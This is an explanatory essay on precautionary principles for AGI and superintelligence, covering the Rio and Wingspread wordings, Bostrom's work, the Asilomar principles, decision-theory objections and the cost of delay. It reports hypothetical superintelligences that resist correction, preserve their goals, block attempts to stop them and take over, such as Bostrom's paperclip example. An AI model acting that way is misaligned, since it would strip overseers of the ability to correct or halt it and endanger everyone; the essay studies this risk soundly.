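# Precautionary principles for superintelligence: the case for building AGI and ASI only to serve humanity's interests

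## What the argument says and where it comes from

Precautionary principles for superintelligence are rules about whether, when and for whom anyone should build AI systems that match or far exceed human intelligence. They have taken the form of a philosopher's maxim, a conference declaration, OpenAI's 2018 charter and a call for a ban. Proponents argue that nobody should build such a system until there is good reason to think it safe, and that anyone who does build one should do so for the benefit of humanity rather than a single company or state.

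Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a capable human, but its exact definition is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the cognitive tests that people take. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also rejects the looser definition given by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI should do pretty much any cognitive task a human can, because this leaves out physical tasks such as getting around. The choice of definition affects when a rule about "AGI" takes effect, and a developer who wants to avoid the rule can argue for a definition that would apply it later.

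Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), counting scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing, and corporations and the scientific community because he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as an intellect.

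Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The "or" in that definition of alignment means a system can satisfy one half of the claim without the other. If a government owned a system that always did exactly what the government intended, the system could pass every test of reliability and still serve only the government. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of the public or even of the wider elite.

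A well-meaning team that sets out to serve everyone could still make a big mistake in the system's goal. Bostrom's example from 2003 is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He also describes a less obvious failure, a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. That would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Anyone judging a developer therefore has to check both whom the system will serve and whether it is safe, because neither establishes the other.

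### The precautionary principle in two wordings

The precautionary principle is the rule that a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before there is scientific proof of the harm. The English term comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the 1970s, when German lawmakers banned some substances suspected of damaging forests, though the evidence was inconclusive. The principle has many wordings, and two of them show how much the wording can affect what it requires.

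The best-known precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that when the damage might be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary on the text, describes this as the first global codification of the precautionary approach.

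Principle 15 states the weak version of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be minor or easy to repair. Under this wording, the people who want protection still have to argue for it.

Six years later, the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group, and its partners gathered 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre. Their statement, printed in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), goes further. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious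 or irreversible, and it drops the condition about cost. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", which the network takes to mean that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its harmlessness. This is the strong version of the principle, which requires action, or forbids the activity, until somebody has shown it to be safe.

Suppose a laboratory is about to train a possibly dangerous system and experts disagree about the danger. Under the Rio wording, a regulator should not put off affordable testing merely because the experts disagree. On the strong reading of Wingspread, the laboratory has to show that the system is safe, and the disagreement counts against it. Wingspread assigns the burden of proof but doesn't specify how much proof is enough. It also calls for an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes everyone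 the activity might affect and examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Superintelligence would affect everybody, so this requirement already leans towards the second half of the AI claim.

Writers on AI sometimes conflate the two versions. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that applies the principle to AGI, presents a Rio-type sentence about scientific certainty as the principle's "strongest formulation". It then treats the principle as a guide to who bears the burden of proof, an idea that comes from Wingspread and is not in Principle 15. This could mislead readers into thinking that the governments that adopted the Rio wording also agreed to make developers prove safety.

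### From Bostrom's paper to the Asilomar Principles

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains most of the AI argument. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would plan better than any human and could develop technologies that no human has, so the first one might have no rival and might be able to block any attempt to stop it. It would also tend to keep its original goal. If its top goal is X, and rewriting itself to pursue Y instead would make X less likely, then X gives it no reason to do the rewriting. A friendly goal would therefore tend to last, but so would a disastrous one, such as making paperclips. Because artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, no one can count on a clever machine turning out decent by itself.

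Bostrom limits the step about keeping goals to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal. He allows that human beings, with their competing drives, may not have one. The step therefore doesn't cover a machine without such a goal, though his point about power would still apply to it.

He recommended giving the first superintelligence philanthropic values. He thought at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of its beneficence. The exact division mattered less to him than making sure everyone got something, because if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would provide a very long and very good life. He warned that its makers might have it serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

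Bostrom's 2003 paper concluded that the way to minimise overall risk was to implement superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk at some point. If superintelligence came first and turned out well, it could protect people from other threats, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom did not estimate how much safer superintelligence itself might become with more years of preparation, and his conclusion depends heavily on that. On his website he now describes the paper as a case for solving the alignment problem before anyone creates superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, but the paper's call for speed makes it awkward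 to cite in support of delay.

The second half of the claim got its standard wording in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the common good principle is that developers should create superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and also "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The chapter is about races to build superintelligence. If several projects are close and the first to finish stands to gain enormously, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Collaboration would help, and it is easiest to agree on early, when nobody knows who will be ahead and would therefore lose by sharing. But early on hardly anybody thinks the matter important enough for a joint project, so Bostrom suggested putting forward a principle first.

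One member of the reading group objected that everyone will support the principle before the technology exists, but whoever pulls ahead will then be unlikely to share, especially with competitors and enemies. Agreeing early is easy because no one knows who will pull ahead, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the agreement later.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, brought more than 100 researchers and other experts to Asilomar in California. The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 in all, of which the last five deal with the longer term:

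- Principle 19 (Capability Caution): since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Principle 20 (Importance): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and calls for care and resources to match.
- Principle 21 (Risks): catastrophic and existential risks call for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".
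- Principle 22 (Recursive Self-Improvement): systems that improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number, need strict safety and control measures.
- Principle 23 (Common Good): this is Bostrom's principle with its two conditions in the opposite order and a contrast added, "rather than one state or organization".

Bostrom spoke at the conference, as his research group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, reported. The organisers do not credit him with Principle 23 in their account of the drafting, but the wording leaves little doubt that he was its source.

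The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes a fairly careful procedure for choosing the principles. Before the meeting, the organisers condensed existing reports into a list and surveyed the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups debated the text and sometimes produced rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed participants on every version and kept only the wordings that at least 90% supported. The principles were later posted online for signature, and an encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, reports signatures from 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

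Not everyone who signed the text shared the worry behind it, and a sentence that people with different views can sign reaches ninety per cent support more easily. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and told the Future of Life Institute that he of course agreed with Principle 19, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He thought this a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, read the same sentence as an instruction to assume the worst case, as cryptographers do.

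None of the five principles requires waiting, either. Principle 21 calls for effort in proportion to expected impact, which is closer to ordinary risk management than to Wingspread. The demand to wait came later, most clearly in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

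### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, and such harm may be impossible to reverse.
2. With harm of that kind, nobody gets to learn by repeated error.
3. Experts disagree about how likely the harm is, and nobody has settled the question.
4. The builders stand to gain most, while everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it.
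5. So nobody should build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe.
6. And whoever builds it owes something to everyone, and should build it for the benefit of all.

The evidence for the size of the harm is mostly expert opinion, much of it collected in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10–25%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who signed a one-sentence statement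 in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The percentages are personal estimates, since there are no past cases to count, but they show that people who know the technology well, including some who profit from it, take the danger seriously.

Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, a piece in the Future of Life Institute's series on the principles, observes that people usually learn from mistakes but that existential risks leave no room for any. This premise holds for extinction, but weaker systems come first, and people can study their failures. Weld told Conn about Knight Capital's automated trading system, which was not at all intelligent but lost $440 million in forty-five minutes. Whether the lessons from such accidents carry over to more capable systems depends on how gradually AI advances. Bostrom thought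 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would leave little time to study anything. If it takes many years, the premise loses some of its force.

Experts disagree more about how much weight to give the danger than about whether it exists. Bart Selman of Cornell told Conn that he was quite certain the risk was not zero. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic, worried about giving it too much weight, because multiplying even a tiny probability by a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. What follows from this disagreement depends on the version of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, premises 1 to 3 support safety research, testing and other measures of reasonable cost. The conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence until certain conditions are met requires the strong version, which puts the burden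 of proof on the builder. Someone who accepts all three premises but not the strong version can therefore reject step 5.

The premise about who gains and who bears the risk matters both for how the benefits are shared and for who decides when a system is safe enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds superintelligence, she shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, because anyone it kills can't be compensated afterwards. The same split between gain and risk weakens the builders' claim to decide alone when a system is safe enough. Each builder gains by moving first, and *An International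 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes them as stuck in a collective action problem, in which even those who fear a catastrophe keep racing. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage was less sure, noting in comments reprinted in *Superintelligence 28* that firms might invest in safety out of self-interest, for instance because customers reward it.

Fairness of this kind does not fully justify the common good principle. A company could pay everyone on Earth a fair price for the risk and still run its superintelligence mainly for its shareholders, rather than "only for the benefit of all humanity." Bostrom and colleagues offer further support from self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will build the first superintelligence, and most people would rather be certain of control over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives.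 Nearly everyone therefore has reason to agree in advance to spread both the wealth and the power. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that sharing would cost the winner little. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give every person alive $40,000 a year. This answers the complaint that sharing is too expensive for the winner, but it does less to support sharing power, which a winner could keep while paying everyone the $40,000.

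## Stating the precautionary principle so that it has a definite meaning

In a 2002 analysis, the philosopher Neil Manson divides every precautionary principle into three parts. The harm condition states how bad the threat must be, the knowledge condition states how well supported it must be, and the remedy states what someone must then do. *Precautionary Principles*, a survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a template by Alan Randall with the same three parts. If the evidence for a threat exceeds level E and its seriousness exceeds level T, the response must exceed level R. A drafter has to set all three levels, and the choices matter greatly. Here are two ways to set them for superintelligence.

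| | Conceivable-threat ban | Proof-of-control rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | Any harm to people | Human extinction |
| Knowledge condition | Someone can imagine how it might happen | There is a credible case that it could happen |
| Remedy | Nobody may ever build superintelligence | Nobody may build it until the builder has shown that people can control it |

Suppose a laboratory has excellent evidence that it can control its system. The proof-of-control rule would allow it to build the system, but the conceivable-threat ban would not, because people can imagine a disaster whatever the evidence. People can also imagine harm from a new vaccine or a chess program, so anyone who applied the same harm and knowledge conditions elsewhere would have to ban those too. Until a laboratory has evidence of control, both rules forbid it to build, so their supporters could campaign together for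 years without noticing that they disagree.

Changing one part of a precautionary principle can reverse its verdict. If the proof-of-control rule keeps its harm and knowledge conditions but its remedy becomes "fund safety research", the laboratory may start building immediately. The labels "weak" and "strong" obscure this, since a principle can be strict in one part and lax in another. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength. That seems too sweeping when two principles differ only in their remedy, but it's a fair warning when they differ in several parts.

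A good reason to reserve a strict remedy for extinction is the distinction that *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* draws between everyday risks, where people know roughly how bad things can get, and irreversible ruin. Someone crossing a road might get run over, but humanity will carry on. A drafter might still find "extinction" too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship or Bostrom's false utopia. "Existential catastrophe" would cover both, but people would argue over whether a given future counts as one.

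### Sunstein's objection and Steel's answer

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked a strong precautionary principle that requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objected that regulation also carries possible risks, so the principle forbids both the activity and its regulation, leaving governments no permitted option. The objection has spread beyond law, and *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes Sunstein's remark that the principle "forbids the very steps that it requires" in a dispute about invasive species.

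The conceivable-threat ban fails in this way. If superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, as Bostrom thought, then banning it could conceivably lead to extinction by depriving humanity of its best defence. Because the rule forbids anything that could conceivably cause such harm, it also forbids the ban.

Randall replies that Sunstein relies on two unstated assumptions: that any risk triggers the principle, however small, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. The first is wrong about most wordings, which mention serious harm. On the second, the philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that often nobody had regulated anything, and that the measures people did take were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products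 containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that regulators tend to act too late. It is less informative about superintelligence, because a worldwide halt would be a much bigger step than a label.

Steel also worked out how to draft a principle that avoids Sunstein's trap. He begins with a constraint on everything else, that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. The drafter then adjusts the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy to one another, a demand that Steel calls proportionality. It has two components:

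- Consistency: the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, choose the least costly.

In practice the drafter sets a safety target, defines the harm as missing that target, and looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent rule.

Suppose a precautionary principle for superintelligence aims to ensure that humanity survives. The least demanding knowledge condition, that someone can imagine extinction, has already failed. The next candidate is a credible scientific argument for how extinction could come about. The drafter then has to check whether there is an equally credible argument that requiring proof of control would itself cause extinction. A critic could argue that careful laboratories would obey the rule while a reckless one ignored it and built the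 first superintelligence. That isn't far-fetched, and if it holds up, the principle used to justify a rule that binds only some builders also counts against that rule. A rule that binds all builders avoids this problem to the extent that someone can enforce it. Efficiency then counts against a permanent ban, because a halt that ends once somebody demonstrates control gives the same protection with fewer drawbacks, as long as the demonstration is reliable.

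Sunstein had a different complaint about modest wordings. He thought they were trivial because nobody really insists on absolute proof before taking precautions. But people have insisted on it, for instance when they used the lack of proof as a reason to ignore early signs that asbestos damages the lungs. Steel adds that even a modest wording restricts the methods a government may use. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a government that takes the principle seriously must use another method when nobody has reliable ones.

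Sunstein does support some precaution. He proposes a principle that requires more than the wordings he calls trivial but applies only to catastrophic harm. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has done something similar in more detail, with eight conditions that cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about it and which precautions are appropriate. Restricting the harm condition to catastrophes removes most of the competing risks, since few policies threaten one. Some remain in the case of superintelligence, because people on both sides claim that the other side's policy could end in catastrophe.

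### Peterson's impossibility argument

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove something more general in 2006: that no precautionary principle can serve as a rule for choosing between actions without contradicting other requirements of rational choice. In his set-up a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes of each act and can compare their likelihoods roughly ("very likely", "not very likely"), but has no numbers. Some outcomes are "fatal", which just means that they fall below a cut-off. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of Peterson's stronger theorem:

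- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Archimedes: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely decent one more likely, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
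- Total order: the decision-maker can rank all the acts, and the ranking does not go round in circles.

Peterson's theorem is that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. The main conflict is between precaution and Archimedes. Suppose an act pays +10, +5, −5 or −10, each with a 25% chance. A second act has the same payoffs, but +10 and −10 each have a 15% chance, while +5 and −5 each have a 35% chance. Both acts have an average payoff of zero. The second act has a lower chance of the best result and a lower chance of the worst, and under Archimedes these changes cancel out, so the two acts are equally good. But if −10 is fatal and a drop from 25% to 15% is large enough to matter, the precaution condition requires the decision-maker to prefer the second act.

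Peterson's other theorem uses a cruder precautionary rule, under which two acts that are equally likely to be fatal must be equally good. That contradicts the idea that, other things being equal, it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely. If two acts carry the same chance of death but one is less likely to cause a broken leg, a sensible person prefers that one. This theorem is a weaker objection to precaution, because a supporter can drop the part of the rule that covers acts with equal chances of death.

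Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his premises. He objects that Peterson's decision-maker must know all the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when people don't, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. This objection limits the theorem's scope, but it is weaker for superintelligence, because people already know about the possible outcome that worries them most. Boyer-Kassem's objection to the Archimedean condition is more important. People who believe in precaution think some outcomes are too bad for any ordinary gain to offset, so they have no reason to accept a condition that lets the two balance.

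He also gives a counterexample to Peterson's precaution condition. A nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can use one of two methods. The first would kill the team in only one scenario. The second would kill them in many scenarios, each less likely than that one but together more likely. The condition compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each method, so it favors the second method, even though that method is more likely to kill the team.

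Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, suggested that a similar theorem could cover outcomes that nobody can compare, which Boyer-Kassem doubted. Rush Stewart, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, then proved one in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025). His theorem drops dominance and total order, and allows that people may be unable to compare some likelihoods and some values. Its precaution condition applies only when each act has exactly one catastrophic outcome, so the leaking plant is no longer a counterexample. Stewart also replaces the exact balance in Archimedes with the much weaker assumption that, for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including one catastrophe, a person may acceptably choose the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in the catastrophe. The precaution condition forbids every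 such choice, so it directly contradicts this assumption.

For superintelligence, people can hold the strict precaution condition only if they think no benefit, however large, would make a noticeably higher chance of extinction acceptable. The proof does not apply to people who think this, and Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) offer a model for them, in which avoiding catastrophe can take priority over ordinary gains. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is the special case of that model in which nothing has such priority. The position is consistent, but it would require turning down a cure for every cancer if the cure came with a noticeable extra chance of extinction.

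Stewart explores a less drastic alternative, which is to compare expected values first and apply precaution only if they don't settle the choice. Suppose reasonable estimates of the chance of extinction run from 1% to 20%, and building has the higher expected value at 1% but waiting has it at 20%. Expected value then leaves both options open, and precaution can settle the choice in favour of waiting. If building had the higher expected value on every reasonable estimate, precaution would play no role. A drafter who wants both precaution and trade-offs can avoid Peterson's contradiction by specifying this order.

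Peterson also limits his objection to using the principle to pick one act over another. He accepts that precaution can guide what people believe or constrain how they reach decisions. A rule about who must produce evidence seems to constrain only procedure, but it picks an act when it forbids a laboratory to build a system, so calling it procedural doesn't fully protect it from the theorem.

### When to plan for the worst case

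Maximin is the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a natural way to make precaution precise, because it requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. But it is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option has a value of either 7 or 6, and another has a value of either 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

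The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under four conditions, which he drew from John Rawls's work on justice:

- No reliable probabilities: nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
- Little to gain: the decision-makers care relatively little about what they might get above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
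- Unacceptable worst cases: the options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that the decision-makers cannot accept.
- Realistic outcomes: only credible threats count.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The table below applies maximin to superintelligence, with three ways the world might be.

| | Today's methods can control superintelligence | Today's methods cannot control it | They can, and a disaster is coming that only superintelligence could stop |
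|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | Great benefits soon | Extinction | Disaster stopped |
| Wait for proof of control | Great benefits later | Life much as it is | Extinction |

If the table has only the first two columns, the worst result of building is extinction and the worst result of waiting is life much as it is now, so maximin favours waiting. Adding the third column makes extinction the worst result of both options, so maximin no longer favours either. We therefore have to use the requirement of realistic outcomes to decide which columns belong in the table.

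The other three conditions are easier to check once the columns are in place. Nobody has reliable probabilities of extinction from superintelligence, only experts' personal estimates. Greg Bognar, a critic of Gardiner, thinks maximin is unnecessary even so, because treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same answers in the cases Gardiner cares about. Defenders of precaution reply that this assumes odds nobody knows. Someone who did trust the estimates could not use Gardiner's principle, but would still have a reason to worry about the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than missing probabilities, since people may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds.

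Almost everyone would agree that extinction is an unacceptable worst case. Less obviously, the condition also requires that the minimum guaranteed by maximin be acceptable. "Life much as it is" would be acceptable to a healthy thirty-year-old, but it may not be to someone with a fatal disease that superintelligence might have cured in time.

The condition that people dispute most is that there is little to gain. It fits insurance, since hardly anyone minds paying the premium as much as losing the house, but it fits superintelligence badly because the whole case for building it is that the gains would be enormous. Jonathan Aldred defends the condition by arguing that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so decision-makers can set the gains aside. This brings back the question raised by Stewart's theorem, and people who think some gain would be worth a noticeable extra chance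 of extinction will not accept Aldred's answer either.

The choice of remedy can narrow the dispute. Under a permanent ban, people give up all the gains of superintelligence, and it is hard to believe that they should care little about losing them. Under the proof-of-control rule, if someone eventually shows control, people lose only what they would have gained in the meantime. That could still be a lot, particularly for those who die waiting. A drafter who wants to rely on Gardiner is therefore better off proposing a halt that can end than a permanent ban.

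A rival rule, minimax regret, accounts for gains directly. For each way the world might be, we compare how each option turns out with the best option available, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the first two columns, people could lose everything they have if we build now, and could miss the benefits of having superintelligence sooner if we wait. The rule favours waiting unless the delay would be as bad as extinction. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it to maximin because it gives some weight to benefits forgone. Unlike maximin, it requires putting numbers on both losses.

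### Tiny probabilities and the evidential filter

Patrick Lin worries that, with superintelligence, a tiny probability of a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. The classic form of this problem is Pascal's wager, in which even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The problem is worse with maximin, because expected value at least weights a disaster by its probability, while maximin treats a one-in-a-trillion disaster exactly like a likely one. Peterson once formulated a precautionary rule that shows the consequence of ignoring probability. It excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a certain level. Since everything people do, including doing nothing, has some non-zero chance of ending terribly, the rule would exclude every option.

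An evidential filter is meant to stop this by keeping far-fetched threats out of the decision. One such filter is the *de minimis* principle, which lets people ignore risks below a certain probability. Regulators already use it, and Peterson builds it into his own precaution condition. But the *de minimis* principle fits poorly with Gardiner's principle, which is for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities. People who can't say whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20% may still be able to say that it's above one in a billion, but for stranger threats even that is guesswork.

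The philosopher David Resnik filters threats by plausibility instead. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, judged by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and simplicity. He stresses that plausibility is different from probability, and that people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. So his filter will let through some very unlikely threats, as long as somebody can explain how they would work.

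Steel discusses a version of precaution that includes such a filter. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Bostrom's account of a superintelligence that out-plans people and keeps its original goal offers a mechanism. It has no precedent and doesn't cover every kind of system, but each step makes sense in ordinary terms, and people who build such systems take the conclusion seriously. That is enough to make it plausible in Resnik's sense, though it would not satisfy a filter that required a documented case.

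The story in the third column of the table has to pass the same filter. "Some disaster might come along that only superintelligence could stop" is too vague to pass, because it describes no mechanism. A specific version might do better, such as an engineered disease that spreads faster than human scientists can develop a vaccine. Its supporters would also have to explain why nothing short of superintelligence could help, which is harder. So far, the argument that losing control of superintelligence could cause extinction is more developed than the argument that waiting to build it could, though further work might change that.

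Experts may disagree about whether a threat is plausible at all. Peterson's suggestion for using precaution to guide beliefs includes a preference for false alarms over missed dangers. It also includes an "ecumenical principle", which *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains as the demand that a precautionary appraisal consider all expert views. Together, these make it hard for a confident majority to exclude a threat from consideration. They also make it easier for a threat to count as plausible, so a drafter who adopts them should be sparing with drastic remedies.

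Even a good filter does not settle how to compare the projects that pass it. Suppose two projects pass, and one carries a very slightly higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that without a further proviso, even this small difference could outweigh any benefit. He considers two kinds of proviso that would prevent this and proves that each conflicts with a condition he thinks any good rule for risky policies should meet. Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, disputes how far these results reach. If Stefánsson is right, a drafter has to decide which condition to give up. For a rule about superintelligence, the least bad choice is probably to state a level of remaining risk that society will tolerate and accept some odd results close to that level. Without such a level, the proof-of-control rule would require the builder to reduce the risk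 to zero, which would amount to a permanent ban.

### Who has to prove what

Defenders of a reversed burden of proof mean that the builder must show safety to a stated standard before starting. Without the reversal, opponents have to show danger to a stated standard before anyone stops. Critics often assume that the builder would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which would stop almost everything, but defenders ask for less than that. The standard can be concrete. Toxicologists, for instance, often set a limit for people by taking the dose that seems harmless in animals and dividing it by 100.

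Putting the burden of proof on builders gives them a practical reason to look for evidence. When a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to know about its risks. Alessandra Arcuri suggests splitting the burden, so that those who want to restrict an activity first provide some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents then have to provide information about it to get approval. This fits the proof-of-control rule well, because critics have to meet the knowledge condition and builders are responsible for the remedy.

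*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* shows how important it is to specify each part of the principle properly. In it, David Klotz argues from evolution that nobody has established the long-term value of general intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics. Klotz concludes that those who want to build AGI must demonstrate that the risks are manageable, and he says explicitly that this is not a ban.

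In Manson's terms, the harm condition is clear enough, since Klotz is talking about extinction. The remedy is less clear, because he doesn't say what would count as "manageable". This matters more for him than for most writers on the subject because he thinks the danger lies in general intelligence itself, so that even a well-aligned AGI would carry it. A laboratory could prove that its system does exactly what people intend and still not have met the burden. It would also need to show that people with such a system would not destroy themselves, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

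Klotz's knowledge condition is the weakest part of his argument. The evolutionary record contains only one species with human-level general intelligence, and that species is still here. Klotz admits that the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, and that a comparison with surviving lineages leaves out all the unintelligent ones that died out. He also considers the objection that intelligence might prevent extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He replies in part that this is speculative, because no generally intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction. But no such species has yet caused its own extinction either. A principle that counts this kind of speculation against AGI but not for it has a different knowledge condition for each side.

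## Weighing the risk of building against the cost of delay

Principle 15 asks only for "cost-effective" precautions, and Steel's efficiency test also depends on cost, so applying either to superintelligence requires some estimate of what people would lose through a delay. The loss from a twenty-year halt would be small if people only went without better software, but very large if superintelligence could have cured the diseases that killed them in the meantime.

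### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can make the mistake of restricting a harmless technology or permitting a harmful one. Supporters of precaution mostly worry about the second mistake. In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued for the opposite approach to AI. Under its "innovation principle", governments should assume that most new technologies do far more good than harm, let people develop them, and deal with specific problems as they arise. The philosopher Max More's similar "proactionary principle", proposed in 2004, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction and requires them to count the benefits that would be lost.

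Missed benefits are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an undeveloped drug would have saved. But the innovation principle relies on learning from mistakes, so although it is a sensible default for translation software, it is a poor one for a system that might cause human extinction.

The economist Kim Kaivanto argues that weak precaution and a weak pro-innovation principle are compatible, because a regulator who follows either has to count both the harm of wrongly permitting a system and the harm of wrongly halting one. The strong versions conflict because each in effect treats one of these errors as harmless. Suppose that wrongly permitting a system would do a hundred times as much damage as wrongly halting it. A regulator who wants to minimise expected damage should halt it if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If wrongly permitting it would be only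 twice as bad, the chance has to exceed a third. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about how much damage a wrongful halt would do.

### Bostrom's go/no-go calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the fullest attempt to quantify the cost of delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the table but will certainly die without surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play goes home safe, whereas without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

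The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view would also count possible future people, but Bostrom left analysis from that view for later work.

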